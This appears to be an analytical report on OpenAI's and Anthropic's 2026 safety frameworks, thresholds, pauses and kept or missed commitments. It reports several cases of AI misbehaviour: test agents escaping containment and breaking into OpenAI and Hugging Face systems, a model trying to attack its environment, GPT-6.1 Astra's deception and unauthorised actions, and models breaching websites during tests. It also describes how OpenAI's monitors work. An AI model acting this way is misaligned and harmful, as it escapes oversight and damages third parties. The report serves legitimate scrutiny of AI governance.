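Outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI delayed the release, because it had not published a release date. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company declined to give one even on September 1. The release came 27 days after the first warning. If each month of delay cost Alder, the invented company, $100 million, it would lose about $90 million in 27 days, and its rule could hold for more than four times as long. OpenAI did lose something by waiting, because Anthropic had opened its strongest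 models to the public in June. But a company that accepts a four-week delay might still refuse a six-month one.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI as following the framework by slowing development until the safeguards were in place. This is less strict than the written rule because development slows rather than halts, but stricter because the safeguards must be in place, not just specified.

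OpenAI never completely halted work on Astra. It arguably complied at once, since it listed stricter controls on August 7 and stopped the Astra work that fell short of them. But a stricter reading would have required it to stop all development of Astra until it had a complete standard. OpenAI was still defining some of its security requirements in the weeks before August 18, while some Astra training continued. The company can reply that the requirement to halt applied only to models that had reached Critical, and that in August it had said only that it couldn't rule out that Astra was at that level. It had the safeguards by the time it confirmed this.

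OpenAI still had to write requirements in August, which also counts against the framework as a plan. Its first framework, from December 2023, already had a critical level, so the company had more than two and a half years to work out what safeguards such a model would need. Anthropic, by contrast, had designed its biological safeguards well in advance. OpenAI lacked a finished standard for the critical level, though it did have a definition to test Astra against, a committee used to making such decisions, and six months' experience with safeguards for High models.

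OpenAI seems to be preparing earlier in biology. Astra scored below the marks indicative of Critical biological ability on all four new tests, but the company had already begun writing four detailed scenarios for that level. It had also brought 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists together for two days to discuss which abilities to watch and how to test for them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

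OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In July, AI agents it was testing for cyberattack ability escaped their containment environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The company had reduced the safeguards on these agents, which did not include Astra, to measure what they could do.

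OpenAI has explained the two-week training pause in slightly different ways. In August it named both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On September 1, it wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in to make its systems more secure. Seetharaman, reporting the same day, also gave the break-in as the cause. According to the system card, OpenAI first tightened its controls on training because of the break-in, and then found that Astra might be Critical.

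The break-in therefore probably caused the pause, though the finding about Astra may have affected how long it lasted. The causes of other measures are clearer.

| What OpenAI did | Likeliest cause | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools on research computers | The break-in | OpenAI did this immediately afterwards |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Mainly the break-in | OpenAI's September account ties the pause to it |
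| Required monitoring whenever models used tools in training or tests | Mainly the break-in | The rule covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | The framework | OpenAI announced this together with the Critical warning |
| Extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools | The framework | OpenAI added this when it decided Astra might be Critical |
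| Held its largest training run until August 28 | Both | The run had to wait for new security and alignment standards |
| Limited access to Astra's strongest cyberattack abilities | Mainly the framework | The limits apply to the abilities that made Astra Critical |

The last of these is open to some doubt, since Fortune (2026) linked OpenAI's new launch approach to both the break-in and the models' growing power. OpenAI told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

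OpenAI might have slowed Astra even without a framework, because its leaders had just seen weaker models attack another company and had reason to worry about a stronger one. But Astra behaved better than those models. OpenAI built a test based on the break-in, in which a model given a very hard task could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. A company that reacted only to bad behaviour might have concluded that Astra needed less caution. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to treat Astra more strictly because of its capabilities.

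The break-in also exposed a weakness in the framework, whose cyberattack rules below the Critical level mainly concerned release and the theft of model weights. The agents did their damage during a test, before any release, when OpenAI had rated no model Critical. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that its product safeguards would have prevented the attack, but it had switched them off for the evaluation. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

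### What the safeguards cost, and who approved them

The new monitoring uses simple detectors to check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems that examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

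OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work being monitored. Suppose Alder spends $50 million a month on running Heron in training and tests. Monitoring all of it would add about $10 million a month, so ten months of monitoring would cost as much as delaying the release by one month. A company in that position would readily pay for monitoring if this let it sell the model sooner. The safeguard is therefore realistic, but OpenAI's willingness to pay for it is weak evidence of how long OpenAI would delay a release.

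OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It did report that part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, equivalent to running about 23 such chips for a year. That is a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size, although the figure excludes computing used by the models that carried out the attacks.

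OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks in which a security specialist would need a working demonstration of a flaw, while the version for approved defenders completed 92%. OpenAI therefore withheld from most customers a capability that many of them would have wanted.

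OpenAI itself decided that these safeguards were enough. Its Safety Advisory Group read an internal report on them and recommended release, and its leaders accepted the recommendation. Four private companies had looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own testers did find some, and the company added defences against them. Without the other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyberattack requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

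Other evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring, but the institute had little time and did not test whether the model would succeed. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

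OpenAI thus approved a model that relied partly on monitoring while reporting that monitoring had become less dependable. It argued that GPT-6 Astra was also its best-aligned model and so less likely to do anything the monitors needed to catch. That may be right, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. On November 16, more than ten weeks after Astra went on sale, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring from within.

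### Astra under the 2023 rule

Under OpenAI's first framework, whether a model could be released depended on the risk that remained after safeguards. Staff would presumably have rated Astra critical before safeguards, so the safeguards would have had to lower the risk by two levels, to medium, for Astra to be released.

OpenAI could have argued that they did. The public version refused most dangerous requests, monitors checked what got through, and only approved users could use the model's strongest abilities. The version for approved users would have been harder to rate, because it could still do most of what made Astra dangerous. Staff would have had to count customer vetting as a safeguard and decide how much a stolen account would matter.

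The second danger, an attack that Astra might start without being asked, fits the old rule badly because the 2023 framework barely covered misalignment. To rate this risk, staff would have had to weigh both Astra's good behaviour in tests and the evidence that it had become harder to monitor.

The old rule probably would not have stopped the release, since OpenAI's own staff would have assigned both ratings. But it would have made the company state more plainly that a model with Critical abilities posed only a medium risk once it had safeguards. Critics could have compared that rating with the monitoring results, but the 2025 rule did not produce one.

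### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had volunteered its August warning about Astra, but confirmed this decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it.

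OpenAI gave up a version that it had expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). However, it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

It is unclear whether the framework influenced the decision. Jain spoke of a safety "bar", not a threshold, and the framework does not set High and Critical levels for deception. The framework could still have applied indirectly. OpenAI had named two ways a Critical model could cause severe cyber harm, and one was the model itself taking unauthorised action. It rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical too, a tendency to deceive people and exceed its instructions would bear directly on whether OpenAI had reduced the risk enough to release it.

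It seems more likely that OpenAI cancelled the model in a separate judgement, under the stricter alignment standards it had adopted over the summer but not yet written into its framework. The company also had a commercial reason, because customers don't want an agent that misleads them and does things they never asked for. If OpenAI would cancel a model without a framework rule, it might also have delayed Astra without one, so the case slightly weakens the claim that the framework caused that delay.

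The same doubt applies to OpenAI's later releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) describes safeguards from research through internal use to public release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. In August, it had said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". So the published framework did not impose these requirements, and OpenAI still had not finished the planned rewrite.

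### Anthropic without a cyberattack threshold

Anthropic had faced a similar decision earlier in the year. Until June 2026, it withheld general access to its Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding security flaws. Its policy did not require this, because version 3.0 had removed cyberattacks from the policy in February, leaving no relevant threshold and no written promise to restrict the models.

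Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both began releasing some models to selected partners first. Only OpenAI had a cyberattack threshold in its framework. This is fairly strong evidence that a company doesn't need a written threshold to hold back a dangerous product. It is weaker evidence that frameworks make no difference, because Anthropic had spent years building tests and classifiers under its policy, and staff who had done that work for biology could apply what they learned to cyberattacks.

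Anthropic's lack of a cyberattack threshold mattered more for what outsiders could check. Anthropic could have opened Mythos to everyone a month earlier or later without breaking any rule about cyberattacks. OpenAI had published a definition of Critical, so once it said that Astra might meet that definition, journalists and critics could ask which work it had stopped and why it thought the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had to answer, though its answers rested largely on its own judgement.

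The companies also differed over training. In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, although it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Those breaches may not have justified a pause, but Anthropic's policy set no level of cyberattack ability at which it would have had to explain why it did not pause.

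## The automated-research threshold

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that carries out AI research. Anthropic worries that such AI could speed up progress so much that other dangers would arrive before the company was ready for them. The company added the threshold in October 2024, has rewritten it four times since, and told investors in November 2026 that the threshold had been met.

### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

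| Version | What meets the threshold | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Strengthen its safeguards |
| 2.1 (March 2025), lower level | A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely | Have ASL-3 security and argue affirmatively that the risk from misalignment is acceptable |
| 2.1 (March 2025), upper level | A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress | Have stronger security than ASL-3 |
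| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI that could compress two years of progress into one | Report on the risk, and delay only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or a doubled rate of progress | The same as in version 3.0 |

The lower level of 2025 described a job, so people who did that job could judge whether a model could do it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what they cost now. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

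Anthropic gives an example of a doubled rate. In a normal year, developers might use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, increasing effective compute 9-fold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

AI would have to triple the pace at which methods improve to reach the example's 81-fold increase in a year. Doubling the pace would make methods 9 times as efficient. With computing power still growing threefold, the total increase would be 27-fold, a third of what the example requires.

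The July revision settled a harder case. Suppose that good ideas are running out and that, without AI, Alder's progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, but AI research assistants keep it at 9-fold. The assistants have doubled Alder's pace compared with what it would have been, since two years at 3-fold make 9-fold, but Alder is moving no faster than before. Under version 3.4, Alder would not have met the threshold, because the new rate must also be double the fastest rate the company has sustained without much help from AI.

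Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace might continue without accelerating. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but under it a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define similar thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Critical requires a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's threshold, but reaching it also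 obliges OpenAI to halt development. Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates progress and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

### Judging the models

Anthropic at first relied heavily on its own employees' judgment. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the automated research tests for them to be useful, so the assessment in its system card was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on supporting tools. The employees knew the job well, but there were few of them, and they worked for the company that had built the model. Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold later that month.

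A later test measured how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mythos 5 scored lower than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so small differences on this test probably mean little.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 but uses it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. A model can therefore speed up research without being released, and a rule that applied only at release would not cover that use.

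In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR read an unredacted version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's worked example, that would mean roughly a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two.

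METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the company revised the definition, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not. The figure is so close to two that the answer depends on which years count as normal and how much of the speed-up AI caused. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration of 2025, but thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

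### The announcement to investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its prospectus is the clearest record of its changing view. On October 26, the company warned in the prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also noted new text on AI safety in that filing.

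On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, reported that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

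The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. The research that speeds up a trend is over before test scores show the change, so a company that waits for the scores will always respond late. But outsiders haven't seen Anthropic's forecast, so they can't check it. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic also redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment.

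Zinner could not locate a separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's safety policy had produced the definition and much of the data, but the company disclosed the finding in a document it had to file to sell shares.

Critics objected more to what Anthropic was doing than to how it had defined the threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on November 18, the day before the share sale. It called the pursuit of recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, "breakneck". Another statement against Anthropic, led by the Center for AI Safety, gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. If the critics are right, measuring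 the acceleration more accurately is not enough, because Anthropic is trying to bring it about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the company's business plan.

### What the policy required

Meeting the threshold created few immediate obligations for Anthropic. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", which can trigger the policy's duties to delay, and the finding about future models may be enough to meet this condition. But those duties also require clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence about rivals' safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to claim a clear lead. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic had strong evidence about rivals' safety either.

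The main procedural duty is an outside review. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters, Anthropic must show the full report to at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company, and ask for public comments within 30 days. It is unclear whether this duty applied in November, because Anthropic had met the threshold without concluding that any current model crossed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request a review in any case.

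Anthropic must also discuss the threshold in its next Risk Report, due by about February 2027. If the company decides before then that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

The policy also lists Anthropic's plans for this level. The company intends to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and test its models' alignment systematically. But these plans come from other parts of the policy, including the nonbinding Roadmap, and meeting the threshold doesn't make them firmer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that the company finished one of these plans, better internal testing for jailbreaks, in October, before announcing that it had met the threshold.

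Anthropic recommends far more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this level should be able to argue that even a state-backed attacker could not steal its models, and that even its own chief executive could not misuse them. Under the policy that version 3.0 replaced, a model at the upper research threshold would have needed security that Anthropic did not have, so the company would have had to stop or invoke its escape clause. A forecast might not have triggered that rule, but Anthropic dropped the rule less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold's successor.

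### The pauses of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced several delays, which some news reports confused with one another. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six-week delay to a model's release, but it was for the training of the next model.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason or purpose |
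|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve, with no end date | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Unstated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and protect the weights |
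| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | To slow recursive self-improvement |

The release pause covers new models, so customers can keep using those already on sale. Amodei spoke only of "general" release, so selected partners might still get a new model early.

The policy does not seem to have required any of these delays. It obliges Anthropic to keep its biological and chemical classifiers at least as strong as the original ones, so a new model that broke through them would have raised a question of compliance. But Amodei complained that the classifiers fell short of what more capable models need, which is a higher standard. He called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalise them later.

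Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue meanwhile. Lifland's model suggests that the 14-day wait would do more, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. These estimates are very uncertain, but they show why the length of a pause can be a poor guide to its effect.

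The commercial cost is also unclear. Rijo puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. If the release pause reduced that by 5%, Anthropic would lose roughly $280 million a month, nearly three times what waiting costs Alder. But Amodei gave no such figure, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares closed almost 16% higher that day. Investors may have been reacting to other news, but they evidently did not see the delays as a disaster.

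Outsiders also can't easily tell how much work stopped. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's staffing changes also suggest that this was more than a routine gap. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others.

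### Planning to notice, but not to respond

This case is evidence against the view that frameworks work as binding commitments. Anthropic removed the burdensome consequences of meeting the threshold before it met it, and when it did hold models back, no rule required it to. It also restricted its Mythos models even though it had no cyberattack threshold.

The planning account is more accurate, but only about measurement. Because Anthropic had defined the threshold, it tracked its own rate of progress, let METR examine the figures, and reported a crossing before its current models had shown one. Its candour also fits Karnofsky's argument that severe consequences distort testing. The admission in November had few consequences for Anthropic under its policy, and leaving it out of the prospectus might have caused legal trouble.

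As a plan for what to do next, the threshold was much weaker. After two years of defining it, Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met it. Of the steps it announced on November 30, the 14-day wait addresses automated research most directly, but the policy had never mentioned a wait. Nolan notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. ABC News reports that he also wants to block companies from training or releasing models above certain thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. Until February, Anthropic itself had promised not to train or release such models without matching safety improvements.

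## Commitments kept, missed and graded

AI companies seldom reach a capability threshold. Most of their promises are routine, such as running tests on schedule, publishing reports and protecting model weights. Counting how many of these promises they keep gives a broader picture of how often they follow through than looking only at thresholds, though they would have done some of these things anyway.

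### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and publishing what their models can and cannot do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

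The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The scores varied even more between kinds of promise. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they need to do to sell the models. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made content, such as with watermarks, but many passed only because they had no image or audio models. The eight with such models averaged 84%. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government.

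Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its main text. Only the lower figure can be right, because the average cannot exceed 21% when 11 companies scored zero and none received full marks.

A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence. The companies had promised to publish only some of this information, and they have good reason to keep quiet about security. The scores therefore don't establish that companies keep the promises that help sales and neglect the expensive ones. Some of the marking was also generous. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

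The study also can't show that the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did six months after a pledge and specify what they would not have done without it. Anthropic now publishes its own account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments.

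### The Seoul deadline

The 2024 Seoul pledge is easier to check, because the test is whether a company published a framework before the Paris summit opened on February 10, 2025.

Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the week or so before the summit. This rush is some of the clearest evidence that a public deadline can get companies to write frameworks. It is weaker evidence of their quality, and Cohere's later came last in SaferAI's scoring.

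The six signatories on METR's list that still have no framework missed the deadline altogether, and the pledge had no penalty for this.

xAI technically met the deadline by publishing a draft on the day the summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It let that date pass without a public explanation and published the finished framework on August 20, more than three months late. In the meantime it had released Grok 4.

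### Other lapses, and what the companies replied

Anthropic disclosed some of its lapses in October 2024. Besides the late tests and the missing safety margin, it reported that it had replaced the tests of autonomous work named in its policy without amending the policy, and that some of its other tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic said that all these lapses posed minimal risk and that it had begun tracking the gaps in its testing.

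The weak tests were the most serious of these. If a company's tests don't bring out a model's full capabilities, the company may wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold, and the rest of the policy then never applies.

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, but withdrew the promise less than two months before it would have come due.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental, although the public could already use the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, and the company replied that it was meeting its public commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

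OpenAI's reply is stronger, because two days later the company released a more capable model, o3, with a system card. But both replies depend on a label that each company chose for itself. If a developer can decide which releases are experimental and which models count as frontier, it can also decide when its promise to publish applies.

None of these lapses seems to have harmed the company much. Alder kept its rule because it expected to lose $1 billion if outsiders discovered a breach. A late model card appears to lead only to some critical articles and an awkward letter, which give a company little reason to delay a launch.

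### Anthropic's Roadmap

Since February 2026, the dated goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap have also served as something close to a test of planning without binding force.

The table combines Anthropic's current list of goals with *Previous goals*, its archive of those it has finished or changed. It gives the first target date for each goal.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
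| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29 |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Recorded as met on April 2 |
| Study what working under extreme security would require | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then mostly met |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as met on July 8 |
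| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour fit its constitution, the public document on how it should behave | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, retired on October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bug hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators working inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | Open |
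| Investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Record all critical AI development and have AI search the records | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | Open |
| Improve security in many areas at once | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added in October |

Seven of the twelve goals are closed. Anthropic counts six of them as completed and one as retired. A strict grader might pass only three: the data report, the prototype and the jailbreak goal. Anthropic recorded two others as met shortly after their target dates, without saying exactly when it finished them. It postponed the study of extreme security by four and a half months and then left out most of the work on physical controls. The company therefore met between 43% and 86% of the closed goals, depending on how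 strictly they are graded.

Anthropic's best result on the list was for its jailbreak goal. In February, it was only moderately confident that it could build an automated system that would match the hundreds of people who look for jailbreaks in return for rewards. It compared the system with their best submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of its biological classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed one or two days, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months. Anthropic chose the test and judged the result, but it had said in advance what it would compare, and it finished almost three months early.

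The constitution goal went less well. Anthropic kept the constitution up to date and assessed its models' behaviour against it, but tested its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it had intended. It also stopped routine checks of training data samples because they found nothing that its other reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to stop the checks, but Anthropic also retired the goal itself. This left the Roadmap without any dated goal for alignment, three weeks before the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective.

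Anthropic had written that it would try not to weaken a goal "because we simply can't execute". Neither change clearly breaks that promise. Anthropic postponed the security study to put staff on the broader security work, which it thought would do more for safety. Outsiders can't check this explanation because they see only a redacted Roadmap, while employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see all of it.

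One of Anthropic's decisions raises doubts about how much the Roadmap adds. After finishing its report on customers' data, the company started a major project to change its practices but set no public goal for it. It said other internal processes would create enough pressure to get the work done. If so, those processes may also have been enough for some of the goals it did publish.

### Two Risk Reports

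Risk Reports are a firmer duty than the Roadmap, and Anthropic has met both deadlines so far, publishing reports in February and on August 14, 2026. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers events up to July 15 and is 186 pages long.

Outside reviewers mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but not always with its reasons. METR (2026) reviewed the February section on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied heavily on its survey of 16 employees and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because later evidence suggested that the model could not do research and development by itself in key fields.

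The August report raised a similar problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, despite METR's doubts about the threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic had similar doubts in private. The unpublished version of the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public statement that the factor was below two was defensible, although the statement left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about.

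What reviewers could see and publish depended on Anthropic. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic kept the right to veto its publication but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more private data, and METR could say where Anthropic had made cuts. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster.

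Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required these reviews, so the company accepted more scrutiny than it had promised. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded a review of the August report but had not done so when the report was published. The reviews that took place were slow. METR published its findings on automated research on November 5, almost four months after the period the report covers and five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

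### Eleven months without filters

In the August report, Anthropic also admitted that its biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed the conversations at the time.

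The gap began when Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions for trusted users, but outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the novices that ASL-3 is meant to stop. Anthropic thinks such a novice could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

Once it found the problem, Anthropic had a model search every message that people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Most of the others came from deliberate safety tests, which left 62. Staff read those and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the problem was very unlikely to have increased the danger in practice, but that there were probably more such problems than it had thought. It now rates the risk its models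 posed in February as low, up from its rating of very low at the time.

Anthropic's policy still contained the pause commitment for nine of the eleven months, so its firmest promise was partly unfulfilled while outsiders, and apparently the company's leaders, believed it was being kept. The threat of a pause gives a company a reason to build a safeguard, but it doesn't ensure that the company will notice when the safeguard is switched off. Anthropic needed better checks, which the February Risk Report had not provided because its writers did not think of the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

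Mowshowitz points to another failure of this kind. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review its records. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but came to value them, because he would have expected mistakes at least this bad but would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

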